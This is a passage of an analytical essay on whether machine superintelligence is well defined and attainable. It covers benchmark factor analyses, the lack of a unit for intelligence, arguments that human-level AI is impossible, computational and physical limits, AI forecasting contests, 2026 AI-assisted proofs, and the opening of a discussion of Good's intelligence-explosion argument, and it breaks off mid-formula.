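Agent C ranks first whichever weights are chosen. Its lead over A is 0.05 × w₁ + 0.7 × w₂ + 0.7 × w₃, where the w's are the weights, and this is positive for any weights that are not negative and add up to 1. Its lead over B is positive for the same reason. C therefore dominates both, meaning that it is at least as good at every task and better at some. Dominance does not require the three tests to have comparable units. An examiner could square all the scores on task 1, or replace them with ranks, and C would still come first. If a machine dominated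 every human being in this way, "smarter than humans" would have a clear meaning however many dimensions intelligence had.

But dominance leaves many pairs unranked, including A and B. It also doesn't measure the size of a gap, so the "far" in "far exceeds humans" needs a separate comparison on each task. And it works only for a limited list of tasks. Leike and Hutter proved that no agent dominates any other across all computable environments, because some environment rewards whatever the apparently worse agent does. Someone therefore has to choose the list, for example by including only tasks that people do or care about.

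A machine is also unlikely to beat people at every task on a long list. Suppose it has a 99% chance of beating them at each of 1,000 tasks. If the chances were independent, the probability of beating them at all 1,000 would be about 1 in 23,000. Abilities tend to be correlated, so the true probability would be higher, but there is still good reason to define superintelligence in terms of "virtually all" tasks.

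Allowing exceptions brings back some of the dispute over weights. If a machine scores 0.99, 0.99 and 0.4 on three tasks and a person scores 0.6 on each, the person comes out ahead only when the third task carries more than about 66% of the weight. Most examiners would put the machine first, which they could defend if the third task were writing limericks, but less easily if it were noticing that a drug trial had gone wrong.

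An average also assumes that strength at one task makes up for weakness at another. If the three tasks were steps in one job that went only as well as its worst step, the machine would score 0.4 and the person 0.6. So a machine could count as superintelligent under a "virtually all" definition and still need people for some jobs. How much that would limit output depends on how the economy combines tasks, which can't be inferred from a definition of intelligence.

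One mind can still be far more capable than another without being better at everything. *Is "intelligence" a simple scalar quantity?*, from the companion website to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that warns against building superintelligence, accepts that intelligence is not a single quantity but replies to critics that humans still far outclass chimpanzees. A chimpanzee is surely better than most people at some things, such as finding food in its own forest, but human advantages in language, planning and toolmaking have mattered far more. The comparison does not show which abilities would be decisive between people and AI.

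The superior abilities do not all have to belong to one system to drive economic growth. Kelly notes that, 200 years into the industrial revolution, no single machine can beat an average person at every physical task, although machines as a class can, and he takes this as evidence against superhuman AI. But industrialisation transformed the economy without such a machine, and a large collection of specialised AIs might do the same.

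### What AI test scores have in common

The choice of weights would matter much less if all abilities rose and fell together, as they partly do among people. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, and he proposed a single "general intelligence", or g, to explain this. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that one statistical dimension typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation in human test scores. Psychologists still disagree about whether g is a real capacity that causes good scores or only a summary of them.

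Researchers can look for a similar pattern in AI by treating models as the people taking the tests and benchmarks, the standard tests of AI, as the tests. Epoch AI compared how pairs of benchmarks rank the same models. On its scale, 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship, and the median was 0.73. Pairs from the same category, such as two mathematics benchmarks, had a median of 0.79, and pairs from different categories 0.68. Some pairs had only five models in common. (Epoch AI gives the number of benchmarks as 17 in one place and 15 in another.)

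Part of this agreement arises because models have improved over time. One of the benchmarks covers models from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025, and almost any test would rank those two the same way. Rankings from a benchmark that covers only recent models could differ more from the others.

Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures as much of the variation between models as possible. It then finds a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures as much as possible of the remaining variation, and so on. Factor analysis, a related method, separates the variation that benchmarks share from the variation peculiar to each one. Epoch AI and Krakauer used principal component analysis. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) and *One Capability or Many?*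 (Zhu, 2026) used factor analysis.

| Study | Models | Benchmarks | Share of variation explained by the largest dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Those created since 2023 | About half |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 with complete scores, out of 39 | 5, out of 14 | 90%, or 77% after removing the trend over time |
| Zhu | 96 configurations with complete scores, out of 421 | 12 | 74.5% of shared variation, or 59.6% after adjusting for release date |

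These percentages are not directly comparable. Zhu's figure excludes variation specific to one benchmark, and Zhu counts the same model at different reasoning settings as separate configurations. Epoch AI had to estimate missing scores from those of similar models. The close match between 75% and 74.5% is weaker confirmation than it looks, because both studies took their scores from the same company, Artificial Analysis. Still, all four studies found that one dimension explains much more of the variation in scores than any other.

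The reason one dimension explains so much is less clear. Epoch AI describes two possibilities. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves that ability improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them and developers work on them all at once, so benchmark scores would look much the same as in a deep world.

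The difference matters for forecasts. In the deep world, an AI that became much better at AI research would become better at law and medicine as a by-product. In the contingent world, someone would have to pay for each improvement separately, although an AI that was good at research might do much of the work.

Epoch AI's second dimension offers a little evidence for the contingent world. Models scored highly on it if they were good at "agentic" tasks, such as operating a computer over many steps, but relatively weak at vision and very hard mathematics. The top five models were all versions of Claude, so Epoch AI named the dimension "Claudiness". Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and this did not also make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. But the dimension was only borderline statistically significant, and it describes models from 2024 and 2025.

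Krakauer argues that a single general factor now accounts for less of the difference between models. On four benchmarks, the largest dimension explained 92% of the variation among eight models released from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among seven models from the next six months, and 64% among four models released after that. Krakauer links the fall to "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering and improved more at mathematics and science than at recalling facts.

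Krakauer acknowledges that a sample of four models is too small to establish this. The scores of four models can vary along at most three independent dimensions, so the largest dimension would explain at least a third of the variation even if the scores were random. When Krakauer instead kept all the earlier models and added new ones in order of release, the largest dimension's share of the variation stayed above 90%.

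Krakauer also removed the general factor from the five-benchmark data and found that most of the remaining correlations between benchmarks were negative, with an average of −0.24. When five benchmarks contribute almost equally to a factor, removing it forces the average remaining correlation to about −0.25, whatever the models are like, so the negative average is weak evidence of hidden specialisation. The correlations between individual pairs are more informative. Competition mathematics still correlated positively with difficult science questions, and school arithmetic with writing code.

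Zhu's study is the most relevant to the economic question, because four of its twelve benchmarks imitate paid professional work or multi-step tasks that use software tools. After adjusting for release date, Zhu found that these four did not form a separate "economic" factor. Zhu also predicted a model's score on each of the four from its scores on the other eleven benchmarks. A simple average of the eleven explained 77% of the variation, and a combination of three factors explained 81%.

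The three factors gave a statistically clear improvement over a single index with the methods that predicted best, but did worse than the index with another family of methods. They also helped to predict most of the non-economic benchmarks, so the extra information was not specifically about economic work. A single index therefore predicts scores on work-like tests quite well. Zhu cautions that the data don't show whether those scores predict performance in real jobs.

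Other researchers have found different numbers of factors. Zhu cites studies that found one factor in 591 models, three in 29 models and eight in 60 models. The *ADELE technical blog*, on AI evaluation, attributes such disagreements partly to changes over time in the AI systems tested.

### Why this does not put people and machines on one scale

A general factor describes how the members of a group differ from one another. Newer and more expensive cars tend to have better brakes, engines and heating, so a single factor would explain much of the variation among cars, but it could not be used to compare a car with a horse.

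In *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, Lewis (2026) applies this reasoning to people and AI. Human brains are roughly alike, so one dimension summarises the differences between people fairly well. The same is true of language models, but their dimension is only weakly related to the human one. Lewis expects AI benchmarks to be a poor summary of people, and IQ tests a poor summary of models. He suggests that a bat scientist might describe humans as having astonishing vision but atrocious biosonar.

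Haznitrama and colleagues provide some direct evidence. They gave ten AI models versions of three tests that psychologists use on people, and found that people and models struggled with different parts. On puzzles that involve choosing the pattern that completes a grid, people average about 81% with pictures, but nine volunteers scored only about 43–44% with strings of symbols. The models, by contrast, did better with text than with pictures.

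In another test, the player opens boxes to find hidden tokens and must remember which boxes are empty. People struggled mostly with memory, and their average score rose from 0.90 to 0.98 out of 1 when they could see a record of their moves. The models always had the record but often failed to use it, especially when they had to read the boxes from an image. GPT-5 scored 0.63 from images alone and 0.99 when text described the same boxes. Only two of the ten models tended to struggle with the same versions of the tests as people did. The human averages are rough because each test had at most 11 volunteers, but the contrasts are large.

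These results are a problem for any single scale that includes both people and models. On such a scale, whoever has more ability should do better on every test, apart from luck. If a person beats a model at picture puzzles but loses to it at symbol puzzles, giving each of them a single score can't account for both results. A second dimension would solve this, but someone would again have to choose weights to combine the two dimensions into one ranking.

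### The missing unit

Even an agreed ranking of minds would not give "twice as intelligent" a meaning, because a ranking shows only which of two minds is more intelligent. To compare the sizes of two improvements, we need equal units, as on the Celsius scale, where the step from 1° to 2° is the same as the step from 2° to 3°. To say that something has doubled, we also need a true zero, which Celsius lacks, so 2° is not twice as hot as 1°.

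Suppose a company releases a better model each year, and three analysts rate the models.

| Analyst | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Apparent trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Steady progress |
| Second | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | Doubling every year |
| Third | 0 | 1 | 1.6 | 2 | Slowing down |

All three analysts rank the models in the same order. The second analyst's ratings are 2 raised to the power of the first's, and the third's are the logarithms of the first's. If the order is all we know, we have no reason to prefer one set of ratings, so we cannot tell whether intelligence is exploding or levelling off.

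Kelly found the same ambiguity when he asked the futurist Ray Kurzweil for evidence that AI was improving exponentially. Kurzweil answered that AI advances one level at a time, and that each new level takes exponentially more computing and more complex algorithms. Whether that is exponential progress depends on whether one measures the levels or the resources.

Benchmark scores do not supply the missing unit. Lewis points out that someone who gets 6 out of 10 on a mathematics test is not 50% better at mathematics than someone who gets 4. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines dozens of benchmarks into one number, looks more like a real scale. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark is

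score = σ(α × (C − D)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

- **C** is the model's capability.
- **D** is the benchmark's difficulty.
- **α** measures how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones.
- **σ** is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 1.

A computer finds the values of C, D and α that best fit all the known scores. If α is 1, a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%, a model one unit below that difficulty scores 27%, and a model two units above it scores 88%.

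The shape of the curve determines these distances. On the S-curve, going from 88% to 95% counts for about as much as going from 27% to 50%. On a straight line, the first gain would count for less than a third as much as the second. Lewis reports that a straight line with a floor and a ceiling fits the benchmark data about as well as the S-curve, so the data do not show which distances are right. The zero point is also arbitrary. GPT-5 once scored 2.7 on the index and now scores 150 because Epoch AI changed the scale.

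Chess ratings do have a meaningful unit, because they translate into the odds of winning. But the odds of winning can exaggerate differences in ability. Lewis gives the example of two job applicants, Alice and Bob, where Alice is 10% more productive. An employer who can detect differences of 1% will choose Alice almost every time, so a rating based on those choices will put her far above Bob. An employer who notices only differences of 50% or more will choose almost at random, so the two ratings will be close, even though Alice is still 10% more productive.

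The most promising candidate for a single scale may be the time horizon, a measure from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI. A model's time horizon is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. Minutes have a true zero and equal units, and time horizons have grown exponentially.

But treating minutes as units of intelligence gives odd results. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of 719. That one update added 426 minutes, more than all previous AI research had added. If we count doublings instead, the update was 1.3 doublings, compared with 8.2 from a one-minute horizon to 293 minutes.

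Lewis prefers to count doublings of the time horizon, because the time people need seems to rise exponentially as a task gets harder for them. A child who has not learned the multiplication tables may take many times longer than an adult to do a sum, but few people would call the adult many times more intelligent. On this view, exponential growth in time horizons means roughly steady growth in ability. Lewis admits that the numbers are equally consistent with ability itself growing exponentially.

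Without a unit, apparent changes in the speed of progress are also hard to interpret. Both the Epoch index and METR's time horizons seem to show progress speeding up in 2024. Lewis suggests that the tests may have caused this. At about that time, developers released the first reasoning models and testers introduced many new reasoning benchmarks, which separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as the older ones and so can make steady progress look faster. Lewis calls the evidence far from conclusive, since the models may really have begun to improve faster.

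Scientists might still find a proper unit for intelligence. Early mercury and alcohol thermometers gave different temperature scales because the two liquids expand slightly differently, and physicists settled on a common scale only after long work on both theory and instruments. Measures of AI differ from one another far more than those thermometers did, and they lack fixed points like the freezing and boiling points of water.

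For now, Lewis considers economic measures the least bad. What customers pay for a better model shows what the improvement is worth to them, though not how much more intelligent the model is. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* also recommends economic data, along with tracking particular milestones instead of combining them into one number. People with quite different theories of intelligence could agree on whether a system had completed a month-long software project without help, even though that milestone is not a unit of measurement.

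## Whether abilities far beyond human ones are attainable

A machine can prove a famous theorem even if no one has found a unit for measuring intelligence. How far machines could outdo people, and at how many things, depends on computers, brains and physics. Some writers argue that even human-level AI is out of reach, which would rule out superintelligence. Others accept that human-level AI is possible but think there is little room for machines to improve beyond it.

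### Is human behaviour too hard to learn?

The boldest claim comes from van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, who say they have proved that machine learning cannot feasibly produce human-level AI. They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has perfect data about human behaviour and can use any learning method, including ones not yet invented. Each item of data pairs a situation with something a person did in it. Dr Ingenia must find a program A, no longer than some fixed length, that picks human-like behaviour in a situation s more often than chance would:

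Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n).

- **B** is the set of all possible behaviours, and **B_s** contains those a person might show in situation s.
- **n** is the length of the longest description of a situation.
- **ε(n)** is the margin over chance. It can be small, but it must not shrink faster than every fixed power of 1/n.

Van Rooij and colleagues argue that even getting a program to choose human-like behaviours slightly more often than chance is NP-hard. If 5 of 100 possible behaviours would be human-like, for example, the program would only have to succeed slightly more than 5% of the time. An efficient method for an NP-hard problem would also solve thousands of other problems for which nobody has found an efficient method, and most computer scientists think none exists.

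Their proof starts from a problem that computer scientists already class as hard. We are given samples with yes-or-no labels and a guarantee that either a short program predicts every label or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. The task is to determine which is true. An efficient learner that worked on any data would make this easy, because we could train it on the samples and check whether it did better than a coin toss. So no such learner exists unless problems classed as hard can be solved efficiently after all.

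The proof's weak point is the phrase "any data". Guerzhoy (2024) points out in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that Dr Ingenia needs a learner that works on human behaviour, not on every conceivable source of data. Human behaviour has a lot of structure. For example, chess players' moves follow the rules of chess. The mathematics stays the same if we replace "human behaviour" in the proof with "the photographs in ImageNet", a standard image collection. The proof would therefore also show that computers cannot learn to classify those photographs, which they learned to do in 2012.

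NP-hardness describes the worst cases of a problem, and particular cases can be much easier. Finding the shortest round-trip route through a list of cities is NP-hard, and there are nearly 10^80 different routes through just 60 cities. Yet programs have found provably shortest routes through tens of thousands of points.

Guerzhoy considers a possible repair to the proof. People can follow almost any algorithm with pen and paper, including cryptographic scrambling procedures whose outputs nobody can predict from examples alone, so some human behaviour might be unlearnable. But a learner could also study people's written working or the published code. Guerzhoy claims that nobody has proved human behaviour unlearnable, but does not claim to have proved that it is learnable.

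Even if the proof were repaired, it would apply only to imitating humans, and machines can become capable in other ways. Chess programs have reached superhuman strength by playing against themselves, without copying human games. Van Rooij and colleagues call any AI built in the near future "at best" a decoy of the human mind. That matters much less to an economist than to a cognitive scientist who wants to explain thought, because a decoy that designs a working drug adds as much to output as a real mind would.

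### Does AI need a perfect model of the brain?

In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue from the complexity of the brain. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, sets out their reasoning roughly as follows:

1. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human neurocognitive system in software.
2. Emulating a system requires a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
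3. The brain is a complex system, and nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
4. So human-level AI is impossible, and so is anything more intelligent.

They call a system complex if its behaviour depends on more than the last step or two of its history and if averaging it over time loses information. They think no statistical model can predict such a system well enough for engineers to rely on the predictions.

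Rapaport rejects the first step. Emulating a person means reproducing the internal process in detail, but many AI researchers only want a machine that gets the same results in some other way. The machine also doesn't have to be perfect. Landgrebe and Smith want self-driving cars to be as reliable as a mathematical proof, which no human driver is. Rapaport would ask whether the cars cause fewer serious accidents in total than human drivers do.

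The third step is also weaker than it looks, because Landgrebe and Smith argue only that no known type of mathematical model fits complex systems. As Rapaport observes, someone could still find a new type that does. A textbook on complex systems that Landgrebe and Smith cite even describes such systems as "algorithmic".

Language is the clearest test of Landgrebe and Smith's argument. They consider mastery of language both necessary and sufficient for human-level AI, and they say no source of samples could provide adequate training material for it. Developers have since trained models on enormous samples of text, and the models hold long conversations, write software and follow complicated instructions. Landgrebe and Smith could still deny that this is mastery, but developers achieved it without a predictive theory of the brain.

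### Are people already universal?

The physicist David Deutsch thinks that human-level AI is possible but that nothing could understand what people in principle cannot. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he calls people "universal explainers", meaning that they can understand anything that can be explained. The idea resembles the theorem that a universal computer, given enough time and memory, can run any program that any other computer can run. If he is right, no machine could have ideas that we are incapable of understanding, as chimpanzees are incapable of understanding ours.

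The theorem covers only computation. The claim that people can understand every explanation is a conjecture, and the success of science so far is decent evidence for it but not proof. Even if the conjecture is true, the condition about time and memory matters most. A language model with 100 billion adjustable numbers performs roughly 200 billion arithmetic operations to produce one word or part of a word. A person could do the same arithmetic by hand, but at one operation a second, without sleep, the first word would take more than 6,000 years.

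So Deutsch's claim rules out, at most, Bostrom's "quality" superintelligence, which does things that people cannot. The claim is compatible with machines that think much faster than people or work in enormous numbers, and forecasts of explosive growth require no more than that.

### The cost of computation

Dettmers, a computer scientist known for making AI models cheaper to run, objects on physical grounds in *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025). Computing requires moving information as well as transforming it. Smaller transistors make arithmetic efficient, but fetching data from memory remains slow and inefficient because the data have to travel. On modern chips, memory takes up nearly all the space.

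Dettmers thinks the performance per dollar of GPUs, the chips that run most AI, peaked around 2018. Since then, manufacturers have relied on one-time improvements, such as storing each number in 16 bits, then 8, then 4. Each equal step of progress in AI also needs several times more resources than the one before. In December 2025, Dettmers expected scaling to continue for "maybe one, maybe two more years" before it became physically infeasible.

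Genewein and colleagues describe the same history more optimistically. They estimate that computing power per dollar has grown about 1.5-fold a year for six decades. Over the past decade, spending on hardware has grown about 2.5-fold a year, and better algorithms have cut the computing needed for a given result by a factor of about 3 a year. Multiplied together, these rates mean that "effective compute" has grown about 11-fold a year, which they round down to 10. The two accounts of hardware conflict about the future but not necessarily about the past, since one-off improvements may have kept the trend going.

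If Dettmers is right that each equal step of progress requires multiplying resources by the same factor, ability rises with the logarithm of effective compute. We can then calculate how much progress would slow if some of the three trends stopped.

| What continues to grow | Effective compute each year | Progress compared with the recent trend |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware, spending and algorithms | 11.25 times | 100% |
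| Hardware and algorithms | 4.5 times | 62% |
| Algorithms only | 3 times | 45% |
| Algorithms only, at half the usual logarithmic rate | 1.7 times | 23% |

A halt in hardware and spending would therefore slow progress by a little over half. Dettmers expects a worse slowdown because he thinks the transformer, the design behind today's language models, is already close to physically optimal. If algorithms also stopped improving, progress would end. But diminishing returns alone only slow progress, and nothing in the argument shows that the limit is at the human level.

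Dettmers gives a reason why *brains* stopped there. Animals can only support as many neurons as their food allows, and a pregnant woman could not absorb enough nutrients to feed two larger brains. If anything, this seems to me to help the other side, because a data centre has no such problem.

In 2024, Dettmers changed the software around a small open model and raised the share of real programming bugs it fixed from almost none to 24%, close to the 25% of the much more expensive GPT-4o. The gain was large and needed no new hardware, but it fits his scepticism because it only brought a weak model up to the level of a stronger one. He expects superintelligence to work the same way, by filling gaps instead of extending the frontier.

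### Which limits lie near the human level

Every machine has limits, and Genewein and colleagues list six kinds. Some are far closer to human ability than others, though they do not sort them that way.

| Limit | Example | Position relative to people |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamental physics | No signal travels faster than light | Far above |
| Logic | No program can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop | The same for people and machines |
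| Complexity | Some problems have no known fast, exact method | The same in the worst case, with room above people in many actual cases |
| Incomplete information | Nobody can measure the atmosphere exactly | Close to the human level on some questions |
| Real time | A five-year study of a drug's effects takes five years | Already restricts human scientists |
| Physical manipulation | Factories take time, energy and materials to build | Already restricts human industry |

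The physical limits on signal speed and energy efficiency are far beyond what the brain achieves. Light travels about three million times faster than the fastest nerve signals. Erasing one bit of information at room temperature takes at least 3 × 10^−21 joules, so the 20 watts that a brain uses could power up to roughly 7 × 10^21 erasures a second. A brain has perhaps 10^15 connections, each passing on about one signal a second. A signal is not equivalent to an erased bit, but the number of possible erasures is millions of times larger than the number of signals.

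Incomplete information is much more restrictive, because greater intelligence cannot make up for missing measurements. In a chaotic system such as the weather, small errors grow exponentially. If they doubled every two days, measurements a thousand times more precise would extend a forecast by only about 20 days.

Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that these limits do not settle whether a superintelligence could, for example, stop people ageing. But the limits closest to human abilities come from the world outside the machine, so they would slow its experiments and construction projects more than its thinking.

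### What computers can do that brains cannot

AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* calls it "a bit suspicious" to assume that people are close to the maximum possible intelligence. Genewein and colleagues give more specific reasons to expect machines to go further:

- **Speed.** Language models can take in several books in seconds, and better hardware lets them think faster or follow more lines of thought at once.
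- **Memory.** A machine can hold far more in mind than a person, and today's models have already memorised large parts of the internet.
- **Copying.** A hospital that needs a second surgeon has to find someone who spent years in training. An AI company can copy a trained system, including everything it has learned, and pause or restart the copies as needed.
- **Shared learning.** Identical copies can pool what they learn by averaging the changes that each one's experience makes to the model. People have to explain things to each other.
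- **Moving between machines.** A system can transfer to a faster computer, but a person can't change brains.

All of these advantages grow as computing gets cheaper, but some drawbacks remain. Brains may be more energy-efficient, and the researcher Neil Lawrence argues that people form deep, abstract ideas because they can communicate so little at a time. Machines that exchange data freely may have less need to form them.

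How much copying helps depends on the task. If one attempt at a problem has a 0.1% chance of success, 10,000 independent attempts have a 99.995% chance of at least one success. That is very useful if someone can recognise the right answer cheaply, as with a proof that a computer can check. It is much less useful for matters of judgement, where we can only average the answers. Suppose the copies' errors have a correlation of 0.5. The variance of the average of n answers is then

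σ² × (0.5 + 0.5/n),

where σ² is the variance of a single answer. Even infinitely many copies would only halve it, because they share the same blind spots. Mathematics and forecasting, the two fields with the most striking results of 2026, fall on opposite sides of this divide.

### Capability, power and forecasting

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think comparisons between people and machines usually leave out the tools people use. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they distinguish capability (what a system can do) from power (the ability to change one's environment). Modern people have almost the same brains as their distant ancestors but far more power, because they have better tools and knowledge. Narayanan and Kapoor consider AI one more tool, so they think the fair comparison is between AI and people who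 use it. They see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than those people.

That last claim is true almost by definition, but it establishes less than it seems to. Someone who copies every move from the chess program Stockfish plays as well as Stockfish but contributes nothing. The economic effect depends on how much the person adds. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that people add hardly anything in chess, but expect few real-world tasks to be like that. They think people will still have to specify what they want and supervise the results.

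They also argue that on some tasks, trained people already do nearly as well as anyone could, because the remaining errors come from chance. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly in teams, at forecasting events such as elections, which we can check. They predict the same for persuading people to act against their own interests, but that is harder to test ethically. Some existing tests ask people to give up a £20 bonus to charity, but people often do that willingly.

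A common measure of forecasting error, the Brier score, shows what they mean. If an event has probability p and a forecaster says q, the expected score is

p(1 − p) + (q − p)²,

and lower is better. For an event with a 70% chance, a forecaster who says 60% can expect a score of 0.22, and a perfect one 0.21. There seems to be almost nothing left to gain. But the 70% depends on what the forecaster knows. Perhaps better research would show that half of these events had a 95% chance and the other half 45%. The expected score would then fall to about 0.15. So the crux is whether human experts have already found nearly all the useful evidence.

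The forecasting website Metaculus has compared teams of professional forecasters with teams of the best AI forecasting programs, or bots, since 2024. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports the bots' average score per question against the professionals, where zero would be a tie:

| Season | Bots' score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
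| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The latest difference is statistically indistinguishable from zero (p = 0.935), but four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot. Combining more bots did not improve the forecasts. A team of all 274 scored −12.08, though it included many weak programs as well as the best ten.

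AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a separate contest open to people and bots, in September 2026. No AI had won it before, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026). One win in a contest with many entrants could be partly luck, but the Forecasting Research Institute had already announced in July that AI had probably matched skilled forecasters on the institute's own test (de Neufville, *Tetlock Among the Machines*, 2026). De Neufville, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters.

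Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has held so far, but only narrowly. We would see a tie if trained people are near the limit and AI stops after catching up with them, but also if AI is about to overtake them. The change between the last two seasons was too small to show which is happening.

Some evidence suggests that AI can forecast better than the best humans. The founder of one start-up says its AI turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a market where people bet on future events (Alexander, 2026, *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*). Alexander believes such claims. But successful founders are more likely to talk about their results than failed ones, and a bot can make money by reacting to news faster than people, without better judgement. It is also unclear how well AI handles other kinds of question, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market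 crash (Alexander, 2026, *The AI Forecasting Agenda*).

### The mathematics of 2026

AI has gone beyond what people had achieved in mathematics, where chance does not limit a good reasoner. On 20 November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that Alpöge found the proof with the company's AI, Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and Lean's community certified it the next day.

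The best mathematicians had tried and failed to prove the hypothesis for 167 years, so a system that helped prove it did more than reproduce what experts can do. The result also counts against Dettmers's view that AI can only fill gaps, since nobody had a proof for the system to catch up with.

Claude's work with Levent Alpöge on the Riemann Hypothesis does not show what Claude could have done alone. Alpöge guided the approach, and an amateur might not have known which ideas to pursue. But Alpöge's contribution shrank as the work went on. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes Alpöge as saying, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly call this a success for a person using AI, but it also suggests that the person's share of such work may become small.

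OpenAI's proof of blow-up in the equations of fluid flow relied more on the number of AI agents used. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) reports that about 10,000 agents found it in 88 hours, which amounts to about 880,000 hours of work, or 440 years for one person working a normal week. The human contribution is disputed here too. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about unpublished work by him and Alpöge, which OpenAI denies having seen.

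Genewein and colleagues list other results from the same period. AI produced hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in a single batch, and a computer-checked proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns how much faster quantum computers can be than ordinary ones. AI also found nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux operating system and drafted fixes for them. Together, these results make it hard to believe that reasoning in general is capped at the human level.

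AI's successes in proving theorems and finding software flaws are weaker evidence about other kinds of work. Such results are unusually easy to check, so thousands of agents can try ideas and quickly discard the failures. Mathematicians also don't need to wait for experiments. AI has proposed new uses for existing drugs as well, but researchers still have to test whether the drugs work, and patients take just as long to respond when the idea came from AI.

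AI systems that excel at difficult tasks may still be unreliable at ordinary ones. Kapoor (2025), in *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology*, a joint statement with people who expect much faster progress, predicts that AI will keep failing at some routine real-world tasks until at least 2029, even as it reaches top scores on existing tests. The proofs of 2026 do not contradict this, because a system can fail thousands of times before it proves a theorem, while payroll has to be right the first time.

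Physical work is a larger gap. Genewein and colleagues leave progress in robotics out of their forecasts. Dettmers thinks robots will improve slowly because they learn from data about the physical world, which are expensive to collect. He adds that factories have already automated most of what is worth automating, though this seems at odds with his remark that physical tasks make up the largest part of the economy. A machine that could do those tasks cheaply would be worth a great deal, but no theorem establishes how soon anyone will build one.

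## Whether AI research can accelerate itself

Designing AI software is cognitive work that needs no robots, so it is among the first jobs that capable AI could take over. Each improvement could then help produce the next. Progress might keep speeding up, or it might speed up once and then fade, depending on how quickly improvements get harder to find and whether research runs short of anything besides thinking.

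### Good's argument and the premise it needs

Good's argument for an intelligence explosion has four steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine would surpass every person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. People designed this machine, so the machine, being a better designer, could design one better than itself.
4. The same is true of each successor, so intelligence rises far beyond the human level.

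*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) points out that Good left the fourth step implicit. It is also the weakest step, because a series of improvements can go on forever and still add up to only a small gain. If the first successor is 10% better than the original, the second 5% better than the first, the third 2.5% better than the second, and so on, no machine in the series is more than about 21% better than the original.

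The philosopher David Chalmers tried to fill this gap in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). Chalmers argues that, unless something intervenes, people will build human-level AI, which will lead to AI above the human level, and then to AI as far beyond the cleverest person as that person is beyond a mouse. The last step rests on a "proportionality thesis": an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If that holds, the gains do not shrink. With a 10% gain in intelligence per generation, the fiftieth successor would be more than 100 times as intelligent as the original. In support, Chalmers observes that fairly small differences between people, such as between Alan Turing and an average person, lead to large differences in what they can design.

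David Thorstad, another philosopher, replies in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that such comparisons cover one short stretch of the scale and are weak evidence about dozens of successive generations. He thinks a claim of long, accelerating growth needs unusually strong evidence, and he gives several reasons to expect the gains to shrink. Good ideas become harder to find, a process can go only as fast as its slowest essential part, and chips will run into physical limits. Exponential growth in computing power has also so far brought only roughly linear gains in skills such as chess.

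The point about chess depends on the choice of scale, since ability has no agreed unit. The physical limits are probably far above the human level. The objections that ideas get harder to find and that slow parts of research hold back the rest are more serious. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, found that doubling the density of computer chips took 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. But an AI company could add researchers by copying its AI systems, without the hiring and training that the chip industry needed. So Thorstad's objection depends on whether the supply of researchers grows faster than the problems get harder.

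### The idea production function

Economists describe this race with an idea production function, which relates research effort and existing technology to the rate of progress. A common version, based on work by Charles Jones in 1995, is

growth rate of A = δ × S^λ × A^(−β).

- **A** is the level of technology. Here it is the efficiency of AI software, or how much work AI can do with a given amount of computing power.
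- **S** is research effort.
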